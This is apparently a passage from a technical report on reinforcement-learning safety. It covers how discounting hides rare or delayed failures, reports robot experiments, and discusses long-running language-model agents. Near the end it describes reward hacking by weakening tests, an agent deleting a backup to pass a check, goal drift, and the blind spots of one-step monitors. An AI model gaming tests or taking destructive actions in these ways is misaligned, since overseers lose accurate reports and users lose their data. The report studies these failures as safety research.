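The methods without a discount rely on a model, and it is hard to replace that model with experience because the methods are sensitive to small probabilities. Alur, Bastani and colleagues give a simple example in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*. An agent in a safe state has two actions, one harmless and one that causes permanent failure with a small probability p each time the agent takes it. The agent doesn't know which is which. It survives forever if it always chooses the harmless action, but eventually fails if it always chooses the other.

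Suppose the agent can practise in a simulator that resets after a failure. It picks an action at random, tries it N times, and keeps it unless it fails. It ends up with the dangerous action if it happened to pick that one and saw no failure, which has a probability of ½(1−p)ᴺ. No other method has a lower error in both possible worlds, because without a failure the agent has nothing to tell the worlds apart. To keep the chance of a wrong choice at or below δ, the agent therefore needs

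N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1−p)

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, derive the same bound for a similar pair of worlds. For δ = 5% it gives:

| Unknown probability of failure p | Trials needed | Time at ten trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 64 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 230 million | 9 months |

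The agent cannot know which row applies. Whatever number of trials it fixes in advance, p could be small enough for the danger to stay hidden. A small p doesn't make the mistake less serious, because the probability of surviving forever is still 1 with the right action and 0 with the wrong one.

A goal is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learnable if an algorithm can get within any required distance of the best policy, with any required confidence, after a limited number of trials. The limit may depend on the confidence, the accuracy and the size of the problem, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues study goals written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They prove that an LTL goal is PAC learnable only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run has met it. "Stay safe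 for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always stay safe" and "eventually reach the target" do not. For every goal that doesn't meet it, they construct a pair of worlds like the pair above.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that safety goals are not PAC learnable. They also show that a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't express the goal as a discounted reward. For any discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, there are transition probabilities for which the best discounted policy is not the safest one. The robot on the roof shows why, since for every γ below 1, a low enough hazard rate makes staying up look better. An average reward, however, expresses the goal exactly for all transition probabilities.

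A designer therefore has to choose between an average reward, which represents the goal correctly but lacks this learning guarantee, and a discounted reward, which an algorithm can learn to a set accuracy but which may represent the wrong goal. Discount annealing does not avoid this choice. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a family of methods that translate temporal goals into rewards with adjustable parameters. With these methods, the best policy for the reward is best for the goal only in a limit that the parameters can never reach.

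Extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, about 23,000 trials are enough in the two-action example. Yang and colleagues list this assumption among the ways around their theorem. Another is for the algorithm to run the available trials and then report how close it can prove its policy is to the best one, though in the worst case the report contains no information.

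### Making safety learnable by changing the goal

Alur, Bastani and colleagues restore learnability by building discounting into the logic that specifies the objective. In their version, "always stay safe" has a value of 1 for a run that never fails and 1 − λᵏ for a run that first fails at step k. The discount factor λ is below 1, so a run that fails late scores almost as high as one that never fails.

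In the two-action example with λ = 0.99, a dangerous action with p = 1 in a million scores 0.9999, compared with 1 for the harmless action. If the required accuracy is 0.01, the agent may choose either. The choice matters only if p is above about 1 in 9,800, and the agent can detect a danger that large with 95% confidence in about 23,000 trials. The number of trials needed no longer depends on p, because a rarer danger changes the score by less than the required accuracy.

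The general proof cuts every run off after T steps, where T is at least log ε / log λ. Later steps change the value by at most ε, so an existing algorithm for a fixed horizon can learn a nearly optimal policy. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the cut-off is 459 steps, so the agent only has to learn to survive for 46 seconds, as with the discounted risk budget of 1%. This doesn't contradict the theorem about "always", because the algorithm learns a policy for a different goal.

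### Traps and asking for help

In the learning results so far, the agent can fail in a simulator and start again, but an agent that learns in the real world may not get a second attempt. In reinforcement learning theory, a *trap* is a mistake from which the agent can't recover. Most theoretical guarantees either assume there are no traps or divide learning into episodes that reset the environment. Without such an assumption, an agent that faces two unfamiliar buttons, one fatal, can do no better than guess.

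Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent delegate its choice of action to an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and takes a best action with at least some minimum probability, but may otherwise act inefficiently. When an action might be a trap, the agent can delegate and watch. If the advisor takes the action, it is not a trap, and the agent can use it from then on. Kosoy proves a limit on how much less reward the agent gets than one that knew the environment from the start. The proof covers finitely many states, actions and hypotheses about the environment. It still assumes discounting, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters to match the discount.

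Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the discount and maximize the probability of survival directly. In each round, the agent's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the objective is the product of the payoffs over all rounds. A product treats a fatal round very differently from a sum:

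| Payoffs over 1,000 rounds | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 in every round | 999 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 999 rounds and 0 in one | 999 | 0 |

The product is also a much stricter standard for a learning algorithm. Theorists usually count an algorithm as successful if its average loss per round approaches zero. Suppose an algorithm's extra risk adds up to 1,000 over a million rounds. The average is only 0.001 per round, but the chance of survival is below e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. To match a perfectly safe policy, the agent has to keep the total extra risk close to zero, not just the average.

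Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They show that in general, any algorithm either keeps asking in a constant share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in the standard, catastrophe-free setting and the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. With this algorithm, the share of rounds in which the agent asks and the loss in survival probability compared with the mentor both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

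In the two-action example, one answer from a mentor who knows the harmless action replaces 230 million trials. But nobody can learn which action is harmless from experience faster than the agent can. The guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor has a constant hazard rate, its chance of survival approaches zero, so the agent can meet the guarantee and still fail.

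## What have experiments measured?

Methods that learn safety values often classify states that lead to failure as safe. The share of such states that a method misclassifies is its *false-safe rate*. On a simulated humanoid robot, a standard discounted method had a false-safe rate of 49% to 60%, but slow learning probably caused more of this error than the discount did.

### A humanoid robot under attack

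Chen and colleagues compared their λ-Reachability method with a discounted baseline on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 joints. In separate tasks, the robot had to balance on flat ground, balance on slopes and stairs, or dodge small balls flying at it. It failed if its body dropped below 20 centimetres or tilted more than 45 degrees. In the dodging task, it also failed if a ball hit it. Each run began with a random disturbance that pushed the robot towards failure. The robot followed a fixed policy, so a state counted as leading to failure if the robot failed later in the run, even if a better policy could have saved it.

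The baseline learned one step at a time from the 2019 equation of Fisac and colleagues, while γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99. For comparison, a second network learned from complete runs to predict the worst margin that would follow each state, without discounting or relying on its own estimates. Chen and colleagues treat the second network's results as the best one could hope for.

| False-safe rate in simulation | Flat ground | Slopes and stairs | Flying balls |
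|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted baseline | 49% | 60% | 60% |
| λ-Reachability (λ = 0.99) | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Learning from complete runs | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

The baseline's warnings also came late. On average, they covered only the last 22% of the time between the start of a run and the failure, compared with 98% or more for λ-Reachability. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gaps are large and appear in all three tasks.

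### Slow learning or discount bias?

At γ = 0.99, even the exact solution of the baseline's equation misses a failure 69 or more steps away if the failure is as deep as the margin before it. The baseline may never have come close to that solution, because it trained in simulation for only 2,000 steps. Its learning targets came from a slower copy of the network, which moved 5% of the way towards the current version every ten steps. These updates add up to about ten full replacements, and each replacement carries information about a fall back by one step. Unless the network generalized from one state to similar ones, it could learn to predict a fall only about ten steps ahead, which is a fifth of a second at the real robot's rate of 50 steps a second.

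Chen and colleagues also ran their own method with λ = 0, and its false-safe rates of 47%, 60% and 60% almost match the baseline's. But with δ = 0.99 the two methods solve the same equation. Both runs therefore have the same discount bias and the same slow learning, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributes to the false-safe rates.

Their other runs allow a rough separation because they vary both the look-ahead (set by λ) and how often an update includes the current estimate at its end (set by δ). The fourth column below gives the distance at which the exact solution starts to miss a failure, when the margin is 1 before the failure and −1 after it. It accounts for the 200-step cap that Chen and colleagues put on the look-ahead.

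| λ | δ | Average look-ahead | Exact solution misses failures from | False-safe rate, flat ground | False-safe rate, flying balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 step | 69 steps | 47% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 2 steps | 70 steps | 32% | 48% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 20 steps | 90 steps | 0.4% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 69 steps | 58 steps | 18% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 69 steps | 66 steps | 8% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 69 steps | 139 steps | 0.2% | 6% |

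The run with λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.9 has almost the same bias as the run with λ = 0, but its false-safe rate is 8% instead of 47% on flat ground, and 18% instead of 60% with the balls. Most of the λ = 0.99 run's remaining error is probably bias, because each round of updates removes at least 90% of the error in its estimates. If so, the discount explains about a sixth of the λ = 0 run's errors on flat ground and just under a third with the balls, and slow learning explains most of the rest.

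Bias still affects the false-safe rate. With λ fixed at 0.99, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.5 raised the rate from 0.2% to 18% on flat ground. Chen and colleagues add that a lower δ can also slow convergence, which may explain some of the increase.

The breakdown assumes the margin stays constant until failure. If the robot recovers from one stumble before it falls at the next, the one-step equation gives more optimistic values than the others, and the share due to bias would be larger. A better test would train the λ = 0 version until its values stop changing, then repeat this with a higher γ.

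### When a shorter horizon does as well

Chen and colleagues then applied the method to recordings of a real G1 robot with 29 joints, after training the networks in simulation. They pushed the robot or threw balls at it, and tracked the balls with motion capture.

| False-safe rate on the real robot | Balance on flat ground | Thrown balls |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted baseline | 45% | 72% |
| λ = 0 | 32% | 54% |
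| λ = 0.5 | 19% | 48% |
| λ = 0.95 | 20% | 32% |
| λ = 0.99 | 20% | 31% |
| Learning from complete runs | 20% | 23% |

Learning from complete runs uses no discount, yet on the real robot it missed 20% and 23% of the states leading to failure, compared with 0.1% and 2.1% in simulation. Much of that error therefore probably comes from differences between the simulator and reality, which no choice of γ can remove.

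In the balance task, an average look-ahead of two steps (λ = 0.5) worked about as well as the longest one. Its false-safe rate was slightly lower, and its warnings came slightly earlier, covering 84% of the time before failure instead of 81%. Its estimates of the margin were less accurate. All these differences are small compared with the variation between recordings.

Chen and colleagues suggest that sensor noise is the reason. A network that learned to look far ahead in simulation relies on a predictable future, and the robot's noisy readings of its own body make the future harder to predict. In the task with the balls, where the motion-capture system gives smooth paths, the longer look-ahead kept its advantage. The result also fits Moldenhauer and colleagues' finding that a discounted controller can tolerate a larger model error than an undiscounted one.

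Noise may not be the whole explanation. The networks for the real robot trained for 10,000 steps instead of 2,000, which gave the versions with a short look-ahead more time to catch up. The λ versions also used two networks instead of one and had extra terms in their training objective, including one for the sign of the value. The baseline and the λ = 0 version solve the same equation one step at a time, but their false-safe rates differ by 13 and 18 percentage points, so some of the λ versions' advantage on the real robot does not come from the horizon.

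### False successes despite a theorem

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues measured large errors in a network's predictions of whether a car would reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The car drives at constant speed and can only steer. The researchers compared the network's prediction for each state with what happened when the learned policy started there. They found these errors even though, by their theorem, the discounted reach-avoid value never indicates success where the agent cannot achieve it.

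| Problem | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car with tight turns | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with wide turns | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game between two cars | 23.3% | 6.7% |

A false success is a state where the network predicted success but the policy failed, and a false failure is the reverse. The theorem covers only the exact solution of the discounted equation, and a network's errors can go in either direction. Near the boundary of the reach-avoid set, the exact value is close to zero, so a small error can give the network's estimate the wrong sign.

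In a simpler experiment, Hsu and colleagues studied a point that moves steadily upwards past obstacles. When they stored the values in a table with 81 by 241 cells, the resulting sets stayed inside the true reach-avoid set as γ increased. A network trained on the same problem also produced sets that were mostly too small, but with some errors near the boundary.

The false-success rates also include states where the network correctly predicts that success is possible but the learned policy is not good enough to achieve it. The rates therefore measure how reliable the network and its policy are together, rather than the accuracy of the value alone.

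Hsu and colleagues then replaced the network's prediction for the car with a simulation of the learned policy. The false-success rate necessarily dropped to zero, because the prediction and the outcome now came from the same simulator. The false-failure rate hardly changed, at 4.8% for tight turns and 2.5% for wide ones.

Simulation is less reliable when the outcome depends on an opponent. In the pursuit game, an attacker tries to reach a target before a defender catches it, and the simulated defender followed a learned policy. Hsu and colleagues tested 59,049 alternative action sequences for the defender, and a second round if the first left the game undecided. In 33% of the sampled states where the simulation had predicted that the attacker would succeed, they found a sequence that stopped the attacker.

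### A pendulum with very little discounting

Castellano and colleagues tested their undiscounted safe-or-unsafe labels on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. They compared the method with the 2019 equation at γ = 0.9999, using five random seeds and episodes of at most 200 steps. Their method failed much less often during training, and afterwards its policy was safe in almost every run. The discounted method was completely safe only if the agent accepted only actions whose value was well above zero, which left it with fewer actions.

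Discount bias probably explains little of this gap, because a failure 200 steps away keeps 98% of its weight at γ = 0.9999. The bias might still hide some very shallow failures, since an episode ends as soon as the pendulum passes the horizontal, where the margin is only slightly negative.

The methods differed in other ways too. The discounted method had no examples of states known to be safe, explored differently, and used settings that Hsu and colleagues had chosen for other problems. The experiment supports the new method as a whole, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from removing the discount.

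### Changing the discount and nothing else

The clearest measurements of discount bias come from calculations with a known model and no neural network, such as the pendulum test in which Omidi and colleagues varied only the discount rate.

Experiments that compare learning methods often change γ at the same time. For example, Hsu and colleagues compared their reach-avoid objective with an ordinary discounted sum on the rising-point problem, where the sum included a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty for hitting an obstacle. Over 50 training runs, the reach-avoid version succeeded more often than the sum with a penalty of 1, and learned much faster than the sum with a penalty of 0.1. But the reach-avoid version used γ = 0.9999 and the sum used γ = 0.95, so their effective horizons were 10,000 and 20 steps. The shorter horizon may explain some of the difference.

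In a second version of the problem, with two thin obstacles, the researchers also changed only the rule for ending a training episode. At first, an episode continued after a collision until the point left the area. When a collision ended the episode instead, the ordinary sum led to success from more starting positions. This is probably because an agent that continues after a collision can still collect the reward at the target, which offsets the penalty. Even with the new rule, the policy still hit the obstacles when it started in the central region below them.

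*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* tests whether a sign-preserving value keeps the boundary of the safe set in place under strong discounting. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and must steer around a circular obstacle. The paper's settings imply a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.95 per tenth of a second, or an effective horizon of one to two seconds. In the plots, the network's learned boundary lies close to a reference boundary computed without a discount. The paper gives no false-safe rate.

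This is an easy case for a short horizon because, with the listed turning rate and obstacle size, a car that can no longer avoid the obstacle hits it within about 0.85 seconds. The collision's weight is then still at least 0.4, so the network does not have to distinguish tiny negative values from zero. The same method might do much worse on the drone, which fails 20 minutes after failure becomes unavoidable.

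### Tests that end too soon

Many of these methods aim at safety without a time limit, but their tests are short:

| Work | Intended period of safety | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, pursuit game | until arrival | 100 steps |
| Castellano and colleagues | forever | up to 200 steps |
| Chen and colleagues, simulation | forever | 1,000 steps |
| *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* | forever | usually up to 1,000 steps |

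At 50 steps a second, 1,000 steps last 20 seconds. Chen and colleagues assume that a robot that is safe at the end of a run stays safe forever, and acknowledge that this can bias their labels. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that has recovered from a push. But a drone that runs out of battery after 12,000 steps would count as safe in a 1,000-step test, and a method that failed to predict the crash would be marked correct.

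A reach-avoid test can also stop too early because it ends when the agent reaches the target. In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) require the agent to keep avoiding hazards after that. In one of their examples, a simulated F-16 has to enter a given airspace without crashing afterwards.

*A Unified Bellman Operator*, from October 2026, reports larger experiments on 11 simulated control tasks in which an opponent disturbs the agent. Each task had 1,500 test runs spread over five training seeds. The average safety-violation score was 0.00 in seven tasks and between 0.01 and 0.03 in the other four. In theory, the agent is guaranteed to stay safe at all times, but the paper notes that this guarantee does not hold under neural approximation.

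The baselines included two methods that tune a penalty to keep the cost within a budget. The budget was zero, which in theory rules out even distant failures, but one of these methods had an average cost of 153 on a running task. The spread between seeds suggests that a single bad training run caused almost all of that cost, and that the failure came from the learning rather than from the discounted budget.

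An average of 0.00 violations per run does not rule out failures, because up to seven violations in 1,500 runs would still round to 0.00. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the agent normally earns one point per step for up to 1,000 steps. The average score was 999.43, so at least one run probably ended early.

Even if none of 1,500 runs of 1,000 steps had failed, that would show with 95% confidence only that a constant hazard rate is below about 1 in 500,000 per step. At ten steps a second, an agent with that hazard rate would fail after 14 hours on average. If the hazard grows over time, as it does for the drone, the short runs are even weaker evidence about later failures.

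An agent with a hazard rate of 1 in 100 million per step has a 99% chance of surviving a million steps. Confirming that rate at the same confidence takes about 300 million steps without a failure, which is feasible in simulation. Chen and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated robots in parallel for 20 seconds each. Running each robot for 49 minutes of simulated time would bring the total to 300 million steps, and each run would be long enough to include a failure as slow as the drone's.

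## What follows for AI agents that run for hours or days?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works in turns, each time writing an action, such as a command or a web search, and then reading the result. Most published methods for training these agents use no discount, but they train in episodes of a few dozen turns and score only the outcome. For a goal such as "never lose the customer's data", they therefore ignore later failures because the episode ends, not because of the discount factor γ.

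### What the training rewards

According to *TRACE* (2026), typical training builds on algorithms such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) gives the formula. Each attempt i receives a single outcome y_i, and its score is

A_i = (y_i − average outcome) / (standard deviation of the outcomes + a small constant)

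If two of eight attempts succeed, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0, each success scores +1.62 and each failure −0.54. In the basic method, every action in an attempt gets the attempt's score, so the first turn of a long success earns as much credit as the last. *StraTA* (2026) explicitly sets γ to 1 because the environment usually gives a reward only at the end. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies a setting where the turns before the last receive no direct supervision.

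A few methods do discount. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that the GiGPO method uses γ = 0.95 per turn, an effective horizon of 20 turns, without testing alternatives. At that setting, the first turn keeps 51% of its credit in a 14-turn success and 8% in a 50-turn success, which *ProCredit* calls a "length tax". Discounting also reduced ordinary performance in the paper's own method, where changing γ from 0.95 to 1 raised task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

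Episodes are short compared with the work people now give agents. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* shows a 14-turn success and a 50-turn failure on the same household task in a text simulation. In *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, one set of runs averaged between 22 and 30 turns. At one turn every ten seconds, 50 turns take about eight minutes, while three days of work contain about 26,000 turns. Both papers describe academic methods, and the companies behind the leading models may use other settings and much longer episodes.

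Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and deletes the only backup of a database. The check at the end of the episode finds enough free space, so the attempt counts as a success, and training makes the deletion more likely. The database is now close to a doomed state, because the next disk failure, perhaps months later, will destroy the data. Raising γ would not help, since γ is already 1 and the disk failure happens after the episode ends. For time limits, Pardo and colleagues proposed crediting the last state with its estimated future value, but that fix is not available either, because GRPO does not learn a value function.

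The cut-off limits what training rewards, but a language model may still predict consequences beyond it. A car controller with a 15-step horizon has no information about step 16. A language model, however, has been trained on a great deal of text about lost backups before this kind of training starts, and it may refuse to delete one even though no episode ever rewarded the refusal. Experiments are needed to measure how reliably a model applies such knowledge over a long run.

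### Does an agent become less reliable as a task goes on?

The best-known data on how long a task AI agents can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the results as showing that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is uneven, however. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful,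 according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed modeling this decline with the simplest survival curve, in which an agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. The agent's 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this assumption, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

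Ord later changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits a *Weibull curve*, in which the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The number s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The difference matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two shapes give these task lengths:

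| Required success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 10% | 133 hours | 296 hours |

METR fits a third curve, the log-logistic, which matches the data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord notes that the log-logistic's 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability, is 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. So nobody knows the true 99% horizon, and an agent that must never fail needs far more than 99% reliability.

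A falling curve of this kind does not even show that the hazard falls within any task. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The curve would still fall.

| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 93% | 72% |
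| 2 hours | 25% | 87% | 56% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 50% | 25% |
| 11 hours | 0.05% | 47% | 23% |

The average drops by 28% over the first hour but only by 7% over the eleventh, because at greater lengths nearly all the successes come from easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. In a standard model of tasks that differ in difficulty, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 is compatible with any true shape of 0.6 or more within each task, including shapes where the hazard rises. METR's data suggest that the differences in difficulty are large. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

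Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. In the table, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 25% of the time on hard tasks and 87% on easy ones. The average is 56%, the same as for a single run at two hours. If the hazard falls during a task, a single run has the same chance of success at more than twice the length, and if it rises, at less than twice.

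Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the formal tests. For the leading models, the matching length was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. In the older data, all five leading models had hazards that differed significantly from constant when Zhao compared runs from separate batches. In the newer data, three of five did, but none of ten did when the analysis used only tasks whose human times METR had measured.

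The test assumes that runs are independent, that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is just a one-hour task that lasts longer. If difficulty grows faster than human time, that would look the same as a rising hazard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty rises unevenly with human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI agents, but difficulty rises steeply beyond that. The long tasks are also the least well measured. In January 2026, METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

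These curves have a more basic limitation for an agent that must never fail, because they count only unfinished tasks as failures. An agent that gives up on a hard programming problem without doing any harm counts as a failure, while one that deletes a backup but finishes the task counts as a success. The time axis also doesn't show how long an agent can work alone. As METR points out, a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

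### Goals that fade during a run

Tests of *goal drift* come closer to this failure. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions, then exposed them to competing goals or had them first pursue a different goal as a means to an end. They measured how far the agents departed from a neutral baseline over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and the environment pushed them towards another goal. The researchers also found evidence that the agents became more likely to continue patterns in their recent history as that history grew.

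If so, the hazard rate rises as more happens in a run, and a short test covers only the early part, where the rate is lowest. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business by Backlund and Petersson, as showing that even capable models can also fail catastrophically in much longer runs, of more than 20 million tokens. Both tests date from 2025, and current models may do better.

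An agent can also lose its instructions altogether. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long run has to shorten its own history. *ECHO* (2026) describes splitting a run into segments that each fit the limit, with a program that reconstructs a shorter history for the next segment. *T1* reports that a mismatch between two length settings caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail, leaving the system with only a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated work, so the runs grew longer and more of them hit their time limits. The same fault could erase a prohibition that the user stated in the first message. In terms of the safety value, the agent's memory is part of its state, and a state without the prohibition may be doomed.

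### Why a violation rate is not a hazard rate

Safety test results are usually given as the share of test scenarios in which an agent broke a rule. Converting that share to a hazard rate requires knowing how often such situations arise in use. If the share is 3% and the situation arises once every 1,000 turns, the hazard rate is 3 in 100,000 per turn, but it is a thousand times lower if the situation arises once every million turns. Test designers often choose tempting situations deliberately, so the frequency of those situations in a test can't be used to estimate their frequency in use.

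A single percentage also doesn't show whether violations are random. An agent with a 3% violation rate might have a 3% chance of breaking the rule in every scenario, or it might always break it in 3 scenarios out of 100 and never in the others. If a job presents the same situation 100 times, the agent has a 5% chance of finishing without a violation in the random case. In the fixed case, 97% of jobs have no violations, and in the other 3% the agent breaks the rule at the first opportunity. Repeating each scenario can distinguish the two cases, as in Zhao's test. Two runs of one scenario would both end in a violation 0.09% of the time in the random case and 3% of the time in the fixed one.

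*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does measure a hazard. An agent can end an episode at any step by making a claim. The analysis records the step of the first claim and models the probability of claiming at each step, given no claim so far, with a separate baseline for each step. An agent that makes no claim in 20 steps is treated as having lasted at least 20 steps, not forever. The same method would work for rule violations. But it provides no information beyond step 20, and extrapolating from the first 20 steps would be risky for an agent whose history keeps growing.

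### A safety value for a shopping cart

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply the safety value to language-model agents in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They train a separate model, a *guardrail*, as a shield that steps in when the learned value indicates that failure would become unavoidable. The guardrail learns from the 2019 equation or its reach-avoid version. Fisac, who helped develop that equation, is one of the paper's senior authors.

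In their main experiment, an agent steers a simulated car by answering multiple-choice questions in text. The failure set contains collisions and leaving the road, and the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In another experiment, an agent manages an online shopping cart with a $50 budget. It can remove at most five items before checkout, and the margin is the budget minus the cart's total.

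The shopping task has doomed states much like those of the braking car. Suppose the cart holds five items at $30 and four at $12. Removing the five expensive items leaves $48, which is within the budget. If the agent removes a $12 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $66, so failure becomes unavoidable with four steps left before checkout. The stated margin does not quite fit this task, because a cart that starts over budget has a negative worst margin whatever the agent does. For the safety value to match the task, the margin has to count only at checkout.

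The formal definition covers all future time, but training uses γ = 0.99 per decision, an effective horizon of 100 decisions. Between the tokens of a single answer, γ is 1, because otherwise a long sentence would use up the horizon. The tasks are much shorter than 100 decisions. In the sample driving prompt, the goal is 90 metres away and the car covers 5 metres per decision, so the drive takes about 18 decisions and an outcome at its end keeps 83% of its weight. An outcome at checkout, five steps away, keeps 95%. These experiments show that a model can learn a safety value from text, but they hardly test how discounting affects failures that develop slowly.

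When used to drive the car, the guardrail reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A comparison system with direct access to the car's position failed in 13%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed in 59%. In the shopping cart task, the guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the small model it was based on succeeded from five. The language models in these comparisons are now well behind the best ones.

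The guardrail's main weakness was that it let through 44% of the proposed actions after which its own fallback policy went on to fail. A guardrail using the exact reach-avoid value would reject all of these that no policy could rescue, so the error must come from the learning or from a fallback policy that was worse than its value implied. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety.

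They also trained a monitor that predicts only whether the next action causes a failure. It barely improved the success rate, even when paired with a recovery policy that drove well on its own, because its warnings came too late for recovery. A monitor that checks a software agent's commands one at a time has the same one-step horizon. It would block a command that leaks a password, but not a seemingly harmless one that makes a later leak unavoidable.

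Extending the method to an agent that works for days raises problems that a larger model would not solve. The amount of money or disk space left shows how close the agent is to failure, but a secret is either leaked or not, so the guardrail would have to learn from labels that lack this information. With a turn every ten seconds, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 17 minutes. The method also needs a simulator that reports real outcomes, which Pandya and colleagues say many agent tasks still lack, and for the deleted backup that simulator would have to cover months.

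### Short horizons on purpose

Some researchers want a short horizon, which this report has so far treated as a defect. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, and it is hardest to spot when it takes several steps. For example, a programming agent could use an early turn to weaken the tests that will later determine its score. If training gives every turn credit for the final outcome, it reinforces that early turn too.

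*MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025) proposes a training method that removes this incentive. The method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without waiting for the result. Neither reading the documentation nor weakening the tests brings an immediate reward, but an overseer can see the use of reading the documentation and approve it. An overseer who sees no good reason to weaken the tests won't approve that, so the later reward never reinforces it. The agent can still learn to take steps that help only later, provided the overseer understands why they would. An action that fools the overseer immediately can still earn approval, but Farquhar and colleagues consider single-step hacking easier to address.

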